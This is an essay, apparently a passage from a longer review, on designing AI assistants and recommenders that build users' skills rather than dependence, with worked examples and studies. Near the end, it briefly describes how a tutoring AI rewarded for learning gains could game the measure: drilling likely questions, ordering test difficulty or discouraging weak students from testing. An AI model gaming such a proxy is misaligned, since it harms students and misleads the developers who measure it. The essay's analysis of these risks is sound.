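Each standard has a weakness. If a year of instant essays makes the first student stop wanting to be a writer, the desire standard no longer counts her failure to become one as a loss. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that satisfying a desire the system created isn't the same as flourishing. But people also drop ambitions for good reasons, and an outsider may not be able to tell the two cases apart. The considered-preference standard handles this better, although nobody can observe what she would have wanted after more thought. The capability standard doesn't depend on her wishes in the same way, but someone has to decide which freedoms matter most.

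All three standards also concern only the student. If her university forbids AI-written essays, both versions of her are asking for help with cheating, which is unfair to other students even if it does her no harm. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue that an assistant should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. They want people's relationships with assistants to be beneficial, preserve people's autonomy and not rest on unwarranted dependence. This is sensible, but it is hard to say when dependence is unwarranted. They would choose the principles for assistants through fair public deliberation, which could produce a rule about cheating but is unlikely to settle how much help a would-be writer should accept.

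### Tonight's wishes and next year's

The student's two wishes also differ in timescale. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI should satisfy people's immediate preferences or challenge them for their long-term benefit, and how much weight to give each.

In an invented example, a student values the practice she gets from writing one essay at 4 and a free evening at 3, so on reflection she would write the essay. At midnight she counts the distant benefit at half its value, or 2, and asks the assistant to write the essay for her. If she does this for all 40 essays in her degree, she ends up 40 units worse off by the values she holds on reflection.

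Kirk and colleagues suggest that an assistant could keep people's abilities from fading by adding friction, meaning small obstacles that discourage them from asking for help. It could also use evidence and argument to help them change their behaviour, "if this is sought by the user". This condition respects the user's choice, but when she asks for help at midnight, she isn't seeking to change her behaviour. Her future self may not deserve the final say either, since in ten years she might be happy working as an accountant and glad she took the help and got some sleep.

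A student could decide in advance by choosing a mode that challenges her. If she tells the assistant in September not to write her essays and in March to forget that rule, it has to choose which instruction to follow. A reasonable compromise would be to let her cancel the rule starting the next morning, a delay like the one on phone limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to build AI that actively supports human flourishing as well as preventing harm. They compare this AI to a good doctor or lawyer, who offers better judgement than the client's but leaves the final choice to the client. To avoid paternalism, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise the system to hold them to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. They would judge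 an assistant partly by whether it helps people finish a task while building their skill to do it alone or supervise it expertly.

That would be a better measure for the student than her rating of the essay. But Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose between theories of well-being based on pleasure, desires, objective goods and virtue, and expect these to reinforce one another. For the student tonight they conflict, because she can have either the pleasure of a free evening or the virtue of perseverance. Consent also protects people less than it seems to, because the company chooses the default setting and many people never change it. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, leave open when an AI may resist someone's wishes and who has the standing to define flourishing.

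### Who may withhold an answer

Paternalism means limiting people's choices for their own good. An assistant that refuses to help a student cheat is protecting other people, and one that withholds an answer because the user asked it to is following instructions. The hard case is an adult who wants the answer, breaks no rule by getting it and has not asked the assistant to withhold it.

*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that anyone who disrupts a tool people reason with must justify doing so in proportion to what they take away, even if the tool isn't literally part of anyone's mind. The paper adds that the user often has the best evidence of whether the tool is helping them or making them dependent, and that some users have no other workable way of doing the task. A blanket rule against AI assistants drafting text might give one student useful practice and prevent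 another, who has a disability, from handing in anything.

Users generally know what they want but often misjudge what they have learned, as in the Turkish mathematics trial. Researchers can correct such mistakes only on average, because no trial can show how one more answer will affect a particular person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also leaves open whether less practice leads to lasting skill loss, and for which people and tasks. This evidence is enough to justify warning users or asking about their aims, but not refusing to help an adult who has answered the question.

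Parents and teachers already make many such decisions for children, with good reason. A ten-year-old can't judge how reading poorly would affect them at twenty. If a decent trial shows an average benefit from withholding answers during a lesson, that is probably enough to justify doing it, because a teacher can watch the child and quickly reverse the decision. A company sees only the request and may not know that a child sent it, so it is better placed to give schools the controls than to make the decision itself.

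A trainee has usually agreed to some difficulty by joining the course. A hospital can reasonably require a trainee radiologist to read a set of scans without AI, but it should base this restriction on the trainee's own results and lift it once they pass. It should not withhold useful AI from a real patient's care to provide practice that old scans with known diagnoses can provide.

An expert should normally be free to let a skill go. Other people may require the expert to keep it only if they depend on it, as passengers depend on a pilot's skill, and the requirement then protects them rather than the expert. A regulator that imposes such a requirement should have evidence that the skill still prevents accidents, and should test for it directly instead of restricting everyday use of the tool.

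Chalkidis and Søgaard want governments to go further and regulate deskilling, because AI companies have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less. They are probably right about the incentive. But a government can set rules for a school or a licensed profession much more easily than for a private conversation, where the same request may come from a beginner or an expert. A programmer with 20 years' experience who opens a project in an unfamiliar language may want to learn the language or only to fix one bug. The assistant would find out more by asking her than by looking up her job title.

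## Objectives and designs meant to build capability

Asking the programmer whether she wants to learn the language helps only if the assistant then behaves differently. Its developers could change the objective they train it to maximise, or keep that objective and change how and when the assistant offers help. Recommender companies have the same choice and have been experimenting for longer.

### Ranking by survey answers

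A platform can ask people about posts as well as recording what they click. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, in which the platform surveys a very small share of its users and trains a model to predict their answers from their behaviour. The model then estimates how everyone else would have answered, and the platform can add this estimate to the ranking score. Facebook has asked whether posts were worth people's time, and YouTube asks people to rate videos it recommended earlier.

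In the invented example of two posts on X, the jibe about renters scored 0.303 and the explanation of compound interest scored 0.177. Suppose the platform adds to each score 0.5 times the predicted probability that the user would call the post worth their time, and that this probability is 60% for the explanation and 20% for the jibe. The explanation then ranks first, by 0.477 to 0.403. With a weight of 0.3, the jibe would still rank first, by 0.363 to 0.357. A survey term therefore changes little unless the company gives it enough weight to outweigh the engagement predictions.

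The wording of the question matters too. Asking "Was this worth your time?" captures considered preferences better than counting clicks, but it doesn't show whether the reader now understands compound interest. Asking "Did you learn something?" addresses learning directly, but people often misjudge this, as the students in the Turkish mathematics trial did. A platform could apply the same method to quiz results, by testing a sample of readers a week later and training a model to predict their scores. It would also have to test similar people who never saw the post, or the ranking would favour posts whose readers already knew the subject.

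*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) collects changes that platforms had already made for reasons other than engagement. In most cases, staff noticed a problem such as clickbait, people labelled examples of it, and engineers trained a model on the labels and used it to adjust the ranking. Facebook made one of the largest changes in 2017 and 2018, when it began to favour "meaningful social interactions" as a stand-in for well-being. By 2021 it had published nothing about whether the change improved people's well-being. Researchers at the telecoms company Telefónica did report better well-being from a health app that matched its suggestions to people's personalities, for example by recommending social activities to extroverts.

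None of the changes in the paper targeted users' skills. The paper criticizes companies for acting only after a problem has become widespread, and mostly on problems their own designers can see. Such companies are unlikely to notice a slow loss of ability among their users.

### Stated goals and self-actualisation

Users could also tell a recommender what they want to use it for. Stray and colleagues (2022) suggest channels built around goals such as learning to play the guitar. The hard part is identifying which videos serve the goal, since a video about the guitar, such as a film of a virtuoso, may teach a beginner nothing.

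Most people don't use recommender controls. Some don't know the controls exist, and others find them difficult or see no point in them. Satisfaction is a poor test of whether a control works. In one experiment, people were more satisfied with a system when it had controls, even though the controls had random effects.

Feedback over longer periods might work better. Stray and colleagues (2021) propose showing people a summary of what they watched over the past month and asking how well it matched their goals. Someone learning the guitar could also record the same piece every month, which would directly measure their unassisted ability.

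The recommender proposal closest to building user capability comes from Knijnenburg and colleagues, who want "recommender systems for self-actualization" that help people develop, explore and understand their own tastes (Jannach, Said and colleagues, 2024, *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*). If a listener likes a Bach suite, such a system might play two recordings of it and ask which the listener prefers and why, whereas an ordinary music service might just play more Bach. After a year of these comparisons, the listener might be able to choose well without a recommender.

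There is little evidence on designs meant to build capability. Jannach and colleagues mention an outline for an experiment and a study of news readers. In the study, readers' stated goals of broadening their horizons or discovering the unexplored influenced what they intended to read. Intending to read an unfamiliar article doesn't show that a reader can judge it well. Researchers in this field also seldom run studies with users. Jannach and colleagues found none among 65 recommender papers at a leading conference between 2022 and 2024.

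### Training an assistant to stop at decisions

Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that the programmer accepts and then has to fix because one assumption in it was wrong. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with Empower, a method that trains an assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

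Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Someone facing eight doors to eight different rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If all eight doors open onto the same corridor, empowerment is zero. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the resulting state, meaning how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. An assistant can increase empowerment without knowing which room the person wants.

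For someone writing a program, Ellis and colleagues use a simpler version:

empowerment = *H*(next piece of text) − *H*(next piece of text, given the later text)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It can't be negative here, so empowerment can't be larger than the first term. If anyone could guess what the programmer will type next, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over how the program turns out. The researchers estimate the first term with a language model:

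estimate = −log₂(probability the model gives to the text)

This is an upper limit, so a high estimate doesn't guarantee that a choice matters. For example, a programmer's choice of variable name can be hard to predict and make no difference to the program.

To create a training example, the method cuts an existing program at a random point and finds the longest continuation whose estimate stays below a threshold, *η*, which means its probability is above 2^(−*η*). The assistant learns to write that much and then stop. In the invented example below, a programmer has just opened a file of exam marks.

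| Next piece of the program | Probability | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the file line by line | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Add each line to a list | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Convert it to a number | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Calculate the median | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Print the result | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Draw a chart | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Ellis and colleagues set *η* to 0.32 in their simulations, so the probability had to be above 0.80. The assistant would stop after the third row and leave the programmer to choose between the median and the mean. In their study with people, they set *η* to 4, which lowered the threshold to about 0.06. The assistant would then choose the median and stop only before the chart. They used this looser setting because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it, so users' approval still influenced how much the assistant did.

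In the simulations, another language model played the programmer on 554 contest problems, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding a little code of its own each time. Assistants trained with Empower nearly tripled its success rate compared with a conventionally trained assistant, an average increase of 192%. Empower also did best when a different model played the programmer. However, the programs in the training data also came from a language model, so these results provide little evidence of how well the method predicts human programmers.

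Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each spent 25 minutes alone on a Python problem, then 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same underlying model without that training, limited to short suggestions.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
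| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

If accepted suggestions were of average length, people accepted about 730 characters from the Empower assistant and 1,690 from the other one. They therefore probably wrote more of the code themselves with Empower, and most preferred it. Encouragingly, this suggests that people don't always favour the assistant that does more. But the study did not measure unassisted ability, because it ended with a questionnaire rather than a new problem to solve alone.

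### Why empowerment is different from skill

A person's empowerment depends on their situation as well as on what they have learned. Someone with an excellent assistant can produce many programs until they lose access to it. An assistant could therefore greatly increase a person's empowerment while their own skill declined.

Empower also uses a language model to determine what is predictable, and the model may be able to predict far more code than the user can. An expert gains nothing from typing another loop to read a file, but someone in their first month of programming learns by writing it. Empower would write the loop for them and leave them to choose between the mean and the median, which they may not be ready to do. As models get better at predicting code, more of each program will also count as predictable under the same threshold, leaving less for the user to write.

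One possible remedy is to estimate predictability from code the learner has written alone. The assistant would then write only what the learner has already shown they can do. Ellis and colleagues did not try this, and their experiments covered only contest problems.

### Rewarding what learners can do later

A more direct approach is to reward an assistant for the change in how well users can do things without help, *K*₁ − *K*₀ in Fan's notation. In reinforcement learning for tutoring, the system chooses between actions such as explaining, giving a hint, setting a problem and supplying the answer, and training favours the sequences that lead to better results for the learner.

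Stray and colleagues (2022) see promise in this technique for education, because the system can plan a whole course and adjust it to each student, while most recommenders consider only the next response. They also say this is hard, because the system has to estimate what the student knows, which it can't observe directly, and people can take three to six months to adapt fully to a changed recommender. At the time, companies had mostly used the technique to increase long-term engagement.

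The choice of reward matters more than the technique. Jannach and colleagues point out that if a system recommends only courses in which a student will get good grades, it may recommend easy ones. The Turkish trial showed that practice results would also be a misleading reward.

Rewarding exam results brings back the credit-assignment problem, since one score has to guide many earlier responses. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this problem in advice about people's lives, and these would suit tutoring too. The method that needs the fewest resources is to score each response for features that research links to good outcomes, such as whether the student makes an attempt before seeing the answer. The one that needs the most is to compare whole conversations by their outcomes. Between these, developers can train a model to forecast the outcome from an unfinished conversation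 and use each change in the forecast as the reward.

Suppose the model predicts that a student will score 50 on next week's test. The tutor gives a hint, and the forecast rises to 53. It rises to 58 when the student tries the next step, then falls to 55 when the tutor gives away the remaining steps. The tutor receives rewards of +3, +5 and −3 during the lesson. If the student then scores 54, the tutor receives a final −1, for a total of +4.

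The tutor's total reward always equals the student's real score minus the first forecast, regardless of the forecasts in between, so the tutor can't increase it by making the student look promising. This technique, potential-based reward shaping, spreads the reward over the lesson without changing which tutor is best. But it works only if the student takes the test. A developer who saved time by rewarding the forecasts alone would train the tutor to produce high forecasts rather than high scores. Simulated students have a similar weakness, because real students may learn differently.

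### Hints, delays and study modes

Companies can change an interface much faster than they can collect exam results. In July 2026, AFP reported that developers under pressure from critics had begun adding "Socratic" functions, mostly for students. ChatGPT's study mode and Gemini's guided learning offer hints and ask questions instead of simply giving the answer.

The trial in Sierra Leone is evidence that guided learning can improve unassisted performance. But it took place in classes with a teacher, a more favourable setting than home, where a student can leave a study mode with one tap.

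Delaying help brought no clear benefit to the students in Berlin who had to read alone first, but it seems to have worked in the chess app, where players had to make a move before seeing the best one. The difference may be that the chess players had made an attempt they could compare with the answer, while the students only had to wait.

A milder design offers hints first and gives full answers on request. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, it did not clearly harm learning.

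Microsoft told AFP that its Copilot assistant warns users about mistakes and reminds them to check its answers. These reminders are useful to an accountant who can spot a wrong total, but do little for someone who can only check by asking Copilot again.

### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users would also pick a role for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them.

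If a tenant wanted to write to a landlord about a broken boiler, an assistant acting as a concierge would write the letter. As a collaborator, it would ask what the tenant wanted to happen and work on a draft with them. As a coach, it would have the tenant write first, then point out that the letter set no deadline for the repair. Whenever the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, and the tenant could overrule it or change its role.

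In this mode, the assistant would also look for patterns over time, such as someone repeatedly seeking reassurance or depending on it for ordinary decisions. It might slow the conversation down, mention the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different role. Anderson and colleagues argue that a new interface would not be enough, because a model trained for approval would keep drifting back towards pleasing people.

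They propose this but report no trial of it. They suggest measuring outcomes including regret, progress towards goals and life satisfaction, none of which is a test of skill. They also consider immediate preferences a reasonable objective for coding and many other productivity tasks. Shen and Tamkin's experiment is a good reason to disagree. Developers with an assistant learned less about a new library, so a programmer may need a coach as much as the tenant does.

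### What developers put in writing

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, listed models that "empower developers and users" among the company's aims. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version that makes human agency one of five main values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This aim is close to user capability and goes well beyond completing a task.

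In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI says it doesn't want a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also warns against one that privately decides what people "really" want. The model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, and should then let the user decide. On this reasoning, ChatGPT could remind an aspiring writer that she wanted the practice, but should not refuse to write her essay for that reason alone.

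Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes another example from the document. When someone asks for help comparing job offers, the model can consider their earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, as long as it shows that it is making this assumption and lets them correct it. The person gets help and can still see how the comparison works.

The rules for earlier instructions are weaker. If a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a cake, the model checks with them first, then places the order if they explicitly cancel the rule. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Under these rules, a student who asks for an essay at midnight would need to send only one more message to get it.

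Anthropic also trains its models on a written document, called a constitution. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A rule such as "offer a hint first when the user is studying" is easier for an outsider to test than good character, but good character might deal better with a case that no rule covers.

Written aims are weak evidence of how a system behaves in either case. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully reflect the new document. OpenAI's earlier guidelines against sycophancy did not prevent the flattering GPT-4o update.

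### Testing support for agency

Benchmarks could help show whether models follow such policies. Anderson and colleagues call for tests that distinguish comforting someone from agreeing with them, and for tests that use long conversations to check whether reliance grows. They want developers to repeat the tests after every major update. A test of support for learning might ask the same algebra question twice, once as a student with an exam next week and once as a parent checking homework. A good model would offer the student a hint and give the parent the answer.

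Such a benchmark would measure the quality of the model's replies, not what the student learned. The two can differ, as they did with the scaffolded tutor in Munich. A high score would be a reason to run a trial with students, and a low score might make a trial unnecessary.

The benchmark that Ellis and colleagues built for coding assistants measures help with the task in front of the programmer. A program that fails its tests scores zero, and one that passes scores

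0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

where tokens are short pieces of text and the person does the reading and writing. Someone who writes a correct program of 400 tokens alone scores 0.82. Someone who writes 100 and reads 300 from the assistant scores 0.92. This is sensible for an expert in a hurry, but it counts a beginner's practice as a cost.

### How these designs could fail

People may not use designs meant to build capability. Suppose an optional study mode raises exam results by five marks, but only 10% of students switch it on. The average gain is half a mark. A default that gives hints first and raises results by one mark would produce a larger average gain, 0.7 marks, if 70% of students kept it. The students who choose the study mode may also be the ones who would have practised anyway, so comparing them with everyone else could exaggerate its benefits. A company could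 avoid both problems by making hints compulsory, but it might lose customers to competitors.

A measure of capability is also a proxy that systems can exploit. The 2022 paper by Stray and colleagues gives the example of teachers who "teach to the test" once scores have consequences. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. A tutor rewarded for *K*₁ − *K*₀ could drill students on the likely questions. If it also chose the questions, it could set hard ones at the start and easy ones at the end. It could even raise its average by discouraging weak students so that they never take the second test.

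Using independent examiners and unfamiliar problems, and counting everyone who started, would make this harder. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose judging AI by how well people's lives go. They add the useful condition that a gain in one area should not hide a serious loss in another. For example, a programmer's progress in design should not cancel out a collapse in debugging. They also say that their measure isn't ready to serve as an AI reward function.

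A company could reduce the temptation by using users' ability as a limit instead of a target. Platforms already set "guardrails", which block a change if it lowers an important metric by more than a fixed amount. A developer could keep training for approval but refuse to release an update that made a test group noticeably worse at working alone.

Measuring skill could require intrusive tracking. To reward individual responses for improving skill, a company would need to link a person's conversations to the results of tests taken months later. These records would show what the person can't do, and an employer might want to use them when deciding whom to lay off.

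Evaluating a whole assistant takes far less data. By the rule of thumb used earlier, about 400 people per group would be enough to detect a two-mark difference on an exam with a standard deviation of ten marks. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking users to opt in to follow-ups, then using the results for evaluation first and for training later only if they prove valid. The volunteers might be keener to learn than most users, but a company could test them without recording what other users have forgotten.
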